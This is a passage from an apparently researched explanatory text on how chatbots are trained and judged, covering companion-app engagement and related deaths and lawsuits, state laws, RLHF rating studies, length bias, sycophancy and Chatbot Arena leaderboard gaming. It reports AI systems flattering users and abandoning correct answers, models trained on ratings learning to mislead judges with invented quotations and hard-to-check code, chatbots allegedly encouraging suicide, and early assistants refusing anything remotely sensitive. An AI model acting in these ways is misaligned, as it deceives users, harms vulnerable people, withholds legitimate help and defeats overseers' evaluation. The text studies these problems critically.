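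The effect was small. Initial intensity one standard deviation higher corresponded, through continued use, to well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. The team measured continued use, time with people and well-being in the same second survey, so people who were already withdrawing from friends may have turned to chatbots, rather than the reverse. Nearly two thirds of the original group didn't answer that survey, and they may have fared differently.

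Even so, the survey gives reason to be cautious about retention, which had looked like a better measure than session length in Chai's tests. A company that judges its app by how many users are still active after a year would count these people as successes, although they were doing slightly worse on average.

A companion's effect probably depends a lot on the user's emotional state. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions and proposes that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state the user is already in, good or bad. Thirty interviews can't establish this, but if it's right, an average effect near zero could hide large benefits for some users and serious harm to others.

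Some harm also comes from users' attachment itself, whatever the chatbot was optimized for. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reported something like grief. They were upset because a companion they knew had changed, and a company could cause the same distress by making a chatbot safer.

### Deaths and lawsuits

In 2023 a man in Belgium died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot on Chai. Euronews, which De Freitas and colleagues cite, reported that the chatbot had encouraged him to do so when they discussed climate change. Chai was testing rewards for continued conversation around that time, but outsiders can't tell whether a reward model chose the replies he read or the language model would have written something similar without one.

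The best-known case against Character.AI is a wrongful-death suit from 2024. According to *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026), the suit alleges that the company's chatbots drew a child into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. Other families sued over suicides and self-harm. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle this suit and several others, which leaves undecided whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

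If the allegations are true, the engagement objective is only one possible cause. A character written as a lover would play along with a child's feelings even if the company had never measured engagement, and weak safeguards would let it continue. But measuring engagement wouldn't have helped, since sending a user to a parent or a doctor doesn't raise the score.

Several states began investigating Character.AI after the 2024 suit. The company voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, but the states complained that the restrictions were incomplete and that a new owner could reverse them. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license to its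 intellectual property.

Character.AI now wants to sell its records of users' conversations as part of a sale. In *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, Rijo (2026) reports that a buyer called Smirks and Pangs signed a $10 million purchase agreement on November 16. The auction was set for December 1. In *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, Constantin (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general opposed the plan and that the records include the chats of 2.1 million minors. People had told these chatbots about their mental health and relationships, so a product built to encourage personal disclosures can expose its users long after they stop talking to it.

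### Which laws reach engagement

Federal regulators have mostly requested information. In January 2025, technology ethics groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about Replika's marketing (Chow, 2025, *AI App Replika Accused of Deceptive Marketing*). That September, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's parent company, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The orders didn't accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

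States have gone further, and *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve of their laws. All twelve require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, as well as a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Most add protections for minors, which generally include measures against maximizing engagement through, for example, points or rewards. XiaoIce's points for reaching higher levels of "intimacy" would be an obvious target of these measures, but only when the user is a minor.

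The main California and New York laws show how differently legislators approach the problem:

| Law | Disclosure and age | Crises | Engagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI; extra duties for known minors | Protocol for suicide and self-harm | Break reminder every three hours for known minors |
| California SB 1119, mostly from July 2027 | Operators determine each user's age or protect everyone as a minor | Referral to crisis services; further steps if a threat is imminent | Memory and push notifications off by default for children |
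| New York S. 9051-B, from January 2027 | No posing as human to minors; operators must check that other users are adults | No promotion of suicide or self-harm to minors | No flattery, emotional appeals or engagement that overrides safety guardrails for minors |

SB 243 does little to limit engagement. Its reminder comes after three hours and only suggests a break, whereas XiaoIce's timeout came after 30 minutes and was meant to force one. BillTrack50's *CA SB243* (2025) summarizes a version of the bill that would also have barred unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive use. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) doesn't list that rule among the enacted law's duties.

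SB 1119, which Eichen and Leong explain in more detail, goes further by changing the product's defaults. Companies must also assess risks before release and submit to independent audits, and harmed children can sue. But a company that takes the required precautions can still train its model to maximize conversation length.

New York comes closest to regulating what companion apps optimize for. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits twelve kinds of features for minors, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Its engagement clause covers only outputs that optimize engagement at the expense of the safety guardrails, so optimizing engagement within them remains legal. A plea such as "I exist solely for you" would clearly count as an emotional appeal, but "I want to say one more thing," which kept people talking longest in the farewell experiment, might not.

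The Business Council of New York State, in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, calls the New York law's engagement clause "vague and circular" because a helpful answer can also keep someone talking. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, relays a more troubling example from the Future of Privacy Forum. The law restricts the use of personal information from earlier sessions, so if a child mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a candy bar the next, the chatbot may not be allowed to use that information to warn them.

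The engagement rules in these laws protect minors, while adults mostly get disclosure and crisis protocols. Michal Luria, who studies chatbot design at the Center for Democracy and Technology, doubts that disclosure does much. Luria says in Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) that almost all users know they are talking to an AI, and that knowing it doesn't stop them from responding socially. The farewell experiments support this, since participants knew that Jessie was a chatbot and many were still too polite to leave without answering.

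## Helpful, honest and harmless: ratings by paid judges

A companion app succeeds when people stay and come back, whereas an assistant has done its job once the user has what they asked for, even if they leave after one reply. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, sorted the requests customers had typed into an early OpenAI assistant. About 46% were for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions, 11% were for ideas, and only 8% were chat. Turns per session were no use for judging such a program, so builders paid people to read replies and say which was better.

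### Three aims and how they conflict

Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021, gave the best-known account of what these judges should look for. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless:

- **Helpful** means that it attempts the task as concisely and efficiently as possible, asks for details it needs, and redirects ill-informed requests. Someone who wants to build a website in assembly language, which is very close to the machine's own code, should hear about easier ways.
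- **Honest** means that it gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of doubt. When it claims to be 80% sure, it should be right 80% of the time. It also shouldn't pretend to have abilities or knowledge that it lacks.
- **Harmless** means that it isn't offensive or discriminatory, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences.

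Askell and colleagues chose these words because they are simple and memorable, and concede that all three are partly subjective.

Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can conflict when more than one person is involved, because an assistant can't help someone build a bomb without harming the victims. Askell and colleagues argue that the aims only appear to conflict when one person is involved, as when an honest opinion of someone's novel may hurt their feelings. If helping a person means serving their best interests, and harming them means acting against those interests, then the hurt and the benefit of hearing the truth can be weighed against each other.

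This argument uses "helpful" to mean doing what is best for the user, which is broader than the list's meaning of doing what the user asks. A student who asks for a finished essay might get a writing lesson under the broader meaning and the essay under the narrower one. A paid judge can see whether a reply does the task but usually knows nothing about the student, so ratings mostly capture the narrower meaning.

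### InstructGPT

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was a 175-billion-parameter language model that predicted the next word of internet text. It often continued a request instead of fulfilling it. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments.

To turn GPT-3 into an assistant, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. They picked people who were good at recognizing sensitive text, mostly agreed with the researchers' own rankings, and wrote good answers to delicate requests. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. The training had three stages:

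1. The contractors wrote good answers to requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 requests.
2. For 33,000 requests, contractors ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst. Ranking nine replies yields 36 pairs, and the team fitted a reward model to these pairs.
3. Reinforcement learning against the reward model followed, on 31,000 requests, with the usual penalty for drifting too far from the model that had learned to imitate the contractors' answers. The team also mixed in some ordinary text prediction so that the model wouldn't lose other skills.

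OpenAI told the contractors producing InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final tests, contractors put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, the team explains, "this is what we really care about". The team says that doing the same in training would have required difficult decisions about what the model should refuse. As a result, InstructGPT usually did as it was told, even when that could cause harm. When asked to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

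The contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The largest InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when the researchers first showed GPT-3 some examples of good answers. It also won 73% of comparisons with a model of the same size that had only imitated the written answers, so training on the rankings helped a lot. On tasks such as summarizing, where everything in the reply should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

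The contractors were judging how well each model followed instructions, which OpenAI hadn't trained GPT-3 to do, so their preference for the small model doesn't mean that it knew more. The improvement took relatively little computing, with reinforcement learning for the largest version using less than 2% of what GPT-3 had needed. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often. The result therefore reflects more than the taste of the original 40, although both groups came from the same two agencies.

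The team had also told contractors to reward humility, and suspects that this is why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. But it still accepted a false premise when a researcher asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and reported what "some experts believe" about the benefits.

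### Anthropic's separate ratings for help and harm

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected ratings through conversation. Crowd workers asked a model with 52 billion parameters for help with anything that could be done in text. At each turn they picked the more helpful and honest of two replies, and the conversation continued from there. The team deliberately let the workers decide what "helpful" meant.

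In other conversations, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the *more harmful* of two replies, so that the researchers could explore its worst behavior. The workers made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. When the team reviewed its workers, about twenty of them had produced roughly 80% of the data.

The two sets of ratings conflicted. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, which makes sense because the most helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is also the most harmful. Larger reward models trained on both sets handled the conflict better, and could learn to favor helpful replies to ordinary requests and polite refusals of dangerous ones.

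Earlier in the project, many of the trained assistants were evasive and gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and is much easier to learn than being helpful. The neural chatbots of 2015 used "I don't know" in the same way.

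The team's method of collecting data made this worse, because workers always picked the more harmful reply. The later turns of these conversations therefore showed the model what to avoid but hardly ever what a good response looked like. The researchers wanted the model to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and planned to have workers pick the best reply in future.

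### Sparrow: one rule at a time

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to make the judgements more specific. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe Sparrow, a chatbot for answering questions, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They chose question answering partly because success is easier to define than in casual chat, where replies can't be judged by whether they provided the requested information.

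Sparrow had 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice" and a ban on claiming to have feelings or opinions. A rater received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and reported whether it had. In another task, raters picked the best of several replies. Factual replies appeared next to excerpts from web pages so that raters could check the claims. The team trained separate reward models on the rule judgements and the preferences, and used both in reinforcement learning.

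When raters tried to make Sparrow break a rule, it did so in 8% of the conversations. When it answered a factual question with evidence, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. By asking raters about each rule, builders can learn what went wrong, which they can't learn from a preference alone. The rules also forbade Sparrow to pretend to be human, whereas Meena's judges had been free to reward a chatbot for saying it was a fan of Roger Federer.

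A rule catches only faults that someone anticipated, and Glaese and colleagues say their list would need substantial expansion before real use. Raters often lacked the knowledge to tell whether the evidence supported a claim. Judging conversations one at a time also misses bias that appears only across many of them, and the team found that its training could make such bias worse.

### What a helpfulness rating records

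A helpfulness rating records which of several replies a reader prefers right after reading them, not whether the advice worked. Suppose someone asks why their boiler keeps losing pressure. One reply confidently lists five causes, and the other asks whether there is any damp under the radiators. A judge who has never repaired a boiler will choose between them in a minute or two, and nobody will check later whether the advice helped fix the problem.

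OpenAI's contractors usually hadn't written the requests they judged, so they had to infer what the user wanted and didn't know how the reply would be used. For a time they also marked whether a reply was potentially harmful, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Helpfulness remained the main measure, although judging it requires some of the same speculation.

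Anthropic's workers wrote their own requests, as users do, but they were paid to do so and may not have needed the answers. Bai and colleagues told them that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, which they could have checked by clicking. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of pairs of replies, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

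Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on two replies they had written to a question about how American presidential elections work. In one, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests Google. The other is fluent but wrong. It puts the number of electors at 270 and the number needed to win at 250, when the correct numbers are 538 and 270. The reward model scored the fluent reply much higher. The honest reply is useless, though, and many people would also pick the fluent one. The researchers conclude that once errors become subtle enough, human feedback no longer penalizes them properly.

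Even so, these ratings are a better guide to a user's interests than XiaoIce's turns per session (CPS), because judges can prefer a short answer that ends the conversation. The ratings' weaknesses arise because judges favor what they notice and enjoy in the first minute. Researchers have measured three of these weaknesses in detail.

### Longer answers

Askell and colleagues wanted assistants to be concise, but ratings have tended to favor longer replies. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that judges choose longer replies disproportionately often, so a reward model can learn to use length as a shortcut to quality. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) is a well-known demonstration of this. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) recounts how a model wrote long answers of lower quality after it was trained to score highly with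 a reward model built from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site.

Length is not always a fault, since a longer answer may simply be more complete. The useful test is whether a judge can tell detail from padding. *One Bias After Another* (2026) gave five reward models pairs of answers to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and varied the length of the right answer. The last column gives the result for long right answers after the researchers had applied a correction for length bias inside the model:

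| Reward model | Picks the right answer when it is short | When it is long | When it is long, after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

Only DeBERTa, which builds on a language model older than ChatGPT, showed the familiar bias toward long answers. It did no better than chance when the right answer was short. The other four models favored short answers, and AllenAI's hardly beat chance when the right answer was long. Their builders may have overcompensated for length bias, or long solutions may contain more steps that a reward model can mark down. The correction helped all four, but it ruined DeBERTa's good result on long answers without improving its poor one on short answers.

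Other remedies also have drawbacks. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 experiment in which two methods for removing length from the reward made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on requests where people wanted the longer reply. Another remedy adjusts the test instead of the reward. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a win rate that statistically removes the effect of length, which brought an automatic ranking of assistants closer to people's votes.

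Builders can therefore measure and correct length bias much better than they could in 2023, but assistants are still wordy. The same review cites a 2025 finding that models often use more words than necessary even when explicitly told to be concise.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, they often accepted the mistake, although they could name the right poet when asked. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

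They also backed down when users challenged correct answers. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 apologized and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic assistant, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

To find out whether the ratings were responsible, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic's crowd workers had made. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted

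P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + ... + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if reply A shows the feature more, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if there is no difference. Each α is the weight of that feature in the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply won, and truthfulness also helped, but no single feature changed a reply's chances of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

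The researchers then wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and compared replies that agreed with replies that corrected it. The reward model for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions grew harder. The test was severe because the researchers had selected each sycophantic reply as the most persuasive of 4,096 drafts.

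Sharma and colleagues found that biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes increased during reinforcement learning against this reward model. But when they used it to select replies by best-of-N sampling, two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured decreased. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the ratings couldn't be the only cause.

Two studies from late 2026 make the ratings look less important still. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. The table shows averages across the three:

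| Test of sycophancy | After predicting text | After imitating good answers | After preference training | Finished model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives up a correct answer when challenged | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the opinion the user has stated | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the increase in agreement and flattery came when the models learned to imitate written answers. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of example answers matters more than what judges prefer. That is convincing for these models, but they may still have picked up some of the earlier judges' preferences by imitation, because developers often take example answers from older chatbots that had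 already been through preference training.

The other study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), used an AI grader to check users' claims as well as the replies. This corrects a flaw in many earlier measurements, which counted all agreement as sycophancy even when the user was right. In the Anthropic data, workers preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 14.5 points when users made a correct factual claim, but only 3.4 when they made an invalid moral claim. On contested moral questions, where a good reply would probably mention the other side, the gap was 14.7 points.

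This fits what Sharma and colleagues found in the same data, a modest preference for agreement that is often justified. The preference also depends on who is judging. In a newer collection, with judges from five countries, the overall gap was 1.5 points, and judges slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to an invalid moral claim. On Chatbot Arena, where unpaid members of the public vote, the more agreeable reply to such a claim had a 23.4-point advantage.

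Sycophancy can also arise after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, as an assistant with a memory might, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points across 14 models. Training cut SmolLM3's rate of giving up correct answers from 66% to 43%, but that is still high, and the finished OLMo 3 gave them up 68% of the time.

### Approving wrong answers

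A padded or flattering reply is fairly easy to spot if you look for it. Wen and colleagues asked whether training on ratings could also teach a model to make its mistakes harder to find. They used tasks with known answers so that they could compare the answers people approved with the correct ones.

In one task, a small language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether a reply came from before or after the reinforcement learning.

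The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, with different rewards. The programming model got its reward for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The last two columns show how often people approved a wrong answer:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in overall approval | Before training | After training |
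| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, judgements made without a time limit | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, public votes on chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had become more convincing, but the share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three. When answering questions, they backed wrong choices with invented quotations and statistics, and argued consistently where the untrained model had sometimes contradicted itself. The programs became harder to read, and the wrong ones often passed every test the students thought of. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the errors they missed.

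This is strong evidence that the problem can arise from ordinary training, without anyone trying to produce a deceptive model. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages from a current assistant. A more capable model will be right more often, but its remaining mistakes may be harder for a judge to find in three minutes.

### What better judging fixes

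Better judges would reduce sycophancy considerably, but they can only choose among the drafts they get. Sharma and colleagues estimated the possible improvement by simulating a perfect judge, one that always prefers the truth. For the hardest misconceptions, they instructed a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 drafts, and selected one. The selected reply was sycophantic about 75% of the time when they used Claude 2's reward model as the judge, and about 25% of the time with the perfect judge.

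Real experts make mistakes, and giving people more time may not be enough. The first row of the table above comes from a reward model trained on careful judgements without a time limit. Wrong answers still became 24 points more likely to win approval from hurried readers, about the same increase as with public votes.

Written criteria, such as Sparrow's rules, help with faults that people can name, but they can also bring back old problems in a new form. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 study which found that, in the checklists used for training, 90% of the weight went to criteria that a reply met by including something. Longer replies met more of these criteria, so replies grew longer again.

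AI judges can apply written criteria cheaply and consistently. Some of the Anthropic team used them to reduce evasive replies, which they attributed to crowd workers rewarding evasiveness. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human harmlessness ratings with the choices of a language model that compared replies according to a short list of principles, but kept the human ratings for helpfulness. The resulting assistant explained its objections where the earlier one had refused to engage, and crowd workers found it less harmful at the same level of helpfulness. For this test, however, the workers had new instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Clearer instructions to the original workers might also have fixed part of the problem.

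Most of the five AI judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) favored longer replies, though Claude Sonnet 4 favored shorter ones. They did well when length reflected substance, picking the complete reply over a cut-off version at least 88% of the time. The criteria AI judges use can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than versions whose judges were told to downplay those values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

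Training on checkable tasks doesn't depend on a judge's taste, because a program can run the code or compare the answer with a known solution. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being correct, accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, but it doesn't extend to flattery. After a final stage of training on checkable tasks, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 had higher sycophancy scores in five of six comparisons. Most of these changes were tiny, but the rate at which OLMo 3 sided with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94%.

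Most requests to an assistant also have no correct answer to check against. In OpenAI's 2022 data, only about 18% of requests were for classification or answers to questions, which a program can score most easily. About 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, where a person still has to choose the reply they prefer.

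## Votes and thumbs: Chatbot Arena and GPT-4o

Paid judges follow instructions, and the companies that hire them can check their work. Members of the public also judge chatbots, by voting for one of two replies or by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They are unpaid and far more numerous, and they usually judge replies to their own requests. In April 2025 two companies ran into problems by relying on these quick judgements. Meta reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, with a version of its model that people couldn't download, and OpenAI had to withdraw an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users.

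### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any request, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The operators could rank models by the share of votes they win, but a model that mostly met weak opponents would then look too good. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that the operators instead use the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that turns paid judges' comparisons into a reward model. Here each number belongs to a whole chatbot rather than to a single reply. On a scale like that of chess ratings,

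P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

Excluding ties, a model with a 10-point lead over another wins about 51% of the votes between them, one with a 50-point lead about 57%, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%. A model can therefore rank several places above another without most people noticing a difference.

The scores are sound only if the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs. Many pairs of models are never compared directly, so the method also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A would beat C, though people's preferences may not follow that pattern. Programmers and people who want a bedtime story could rank the same models quite differently, and a single score mixes their opinions in proportion to how often each group visits the site.

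An outside group runs Chatbot Arena, and customers, investors and reporters can all see how a company's chatbot scores. By early 2025 the Arena score had become the standard way to compare chatbots. It has one clear advantage over the ratings OpenAI collected from its contractors, which is that the voters wrote the requests and know what they wanted. But like the contractors, they judge a reply before they know whether it worked. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such rankings measure how persuasive replies are to typical users. That seems right for questions of fact, but less so for a birthday poem, which is mainly meant to please the reader.

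The data-labeling company Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning reply had invented a line for Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge sells the work of trained judges, so it has an interest in showing that unpaid ones are bad. Its figure is also hard to believe as an estimate for all votes. Surge would disagree with about half of votes chosen by coin toss, so a 52% rate would mean that Arena votes contain no information about quality as Surge sees it. The figure is more plausible if the 500 votes were mostly close or difficult ones.

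### Separating style from substance

In August 2024 the operators, then a research group called LMSYS, had two puzzles to explain. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high, and Anthropic's Claude ranked lower than people's experience of it suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction for length and for markdown, the formatting that produces headings, bold text and bulleted lists. The correction adds the style of the two replies to the formula:

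P(A beats B) = sigmoid(skill of A − skill of B + g × difference in style)

Fitting this to the votes gives an estimate of g, which measures how much voters favor a style regardless of which model uses it. The skill numbers account for the rest. In a made-up example, suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, but A's replies are longer, and judging by votes across the site, that much extra length would win 60% of votes between otherwise equal models. The corrected ranking then ranks A and B equally.

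The ranking changed when LMSYS applied the correction, and the group concluded that style had a strong effect on the votes. Models on the site later became more emotionally expressive, so Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the correction to emoji and sentiment in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* The operators, now called Arena, acknowledge that this analysis is observational. If cheerful replies also tend to be better, correcting for cheerfulness would remove some of the effect of quality too.

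Length and formatting raise the same difficulty, since headings, for example, can make a reply easier to follow. The correction also can't detect errors. If two replies look alike and one is false, a voter who doesn't know the answer may pick either. The correction covers only the features someone thought to count, and a company tuning its model to win votes may find others.

### Meta's entry for Llama 4

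When Meta released its Llama 4 models in early April 2025, one of them, Maverick, immediately ranked second on Chatbot Arena. Users were confused, because they found it worse than some of the models ranked below it. The likely reason, given in the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", instead of the one it released. In an example from Surge AI, a user asks this version what time it is and gets bold text, emoji and a bulleted list of options, but no answer, though a model without a clock could have said in one sentence that it can't know the time.

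The operators responded that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of their rules didn't match what they expected (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They changed the rules and added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

The votes for Maverick were real, and Meta had optimized for what Chatbot Arena measures. The rank misled people because they thought it described a model they could use. But their confusion also points to a problem with the votes, since the model ranked second would presumably not have seemed second-best after a week of work with it. Under Goodhart's law, a gap between votes and usefulness is expected once a company tunes a model to win votes.

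### Twenty-seven private tests

Meta had tested many versions. Singh and colleagues examined data from about two million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the operators let companies enter unreleased models under invented names without having to publish the scores. In March 2025 alone, Meta tested 27 models this way, and 16 more on the Arena's separate ranking for images. Google tested 10 in the first three months of the year. University laboratories tested none, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that only some providers knew such testing was possible.

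Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study because the site seemed to show one of Cohere's models too rarely.

Testing many versions and publishing the best is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models. Every score contains some luck, because it depends on a limited number of votes. If a company enters N versions and publishes only the highest score, then on average

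E[highest of N scores] > E[score of a single entry]

even if all N versions are identical. Singh and colleagues checked this by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's own tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

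How much a company can gain by testing many versions is less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in a summary, but about 50 points from twenty in the main text. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and had nothing to do with the real site. Arena calculated that testing 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also objected that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

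That last objection misses the point, because a company that publishes the luckier of two copies benefits from this error. But the operators are probably closer to the truth about the size of the effect. The copies' scores had margins of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. That is enough to gain a few places but well short of 100 points, and new votes after the release would correct it.

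Fresh votes don't correct for real differences between the versions. If one of the 27 is chattier and voters like that, it will keep its lead. Arena regards this as a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. Whether it is a benefit depends on what "best" means, since a company that picks among 27 versions by votes selects both for the real quality that votes track and for anything else that wins votes. Maverick shows that the second effect can be large.

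### What the votes are worth to a company

Companies that run their own models also gain data by taking part, because they receive every request that visitors send to those models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received 29.7%, and 41 models that were open-source in a stricter sense received 8.9%. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in about 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka.

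Arena answered that open models account for 40.9% of contests and that the critics had left many out. The critics' figures of 29.7% and 8.9% add up to 38.6%, so the two sides' totals are close. They disagree mainly about fairness. Arena says that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, that its rules on testing have been public since March 2024, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI.

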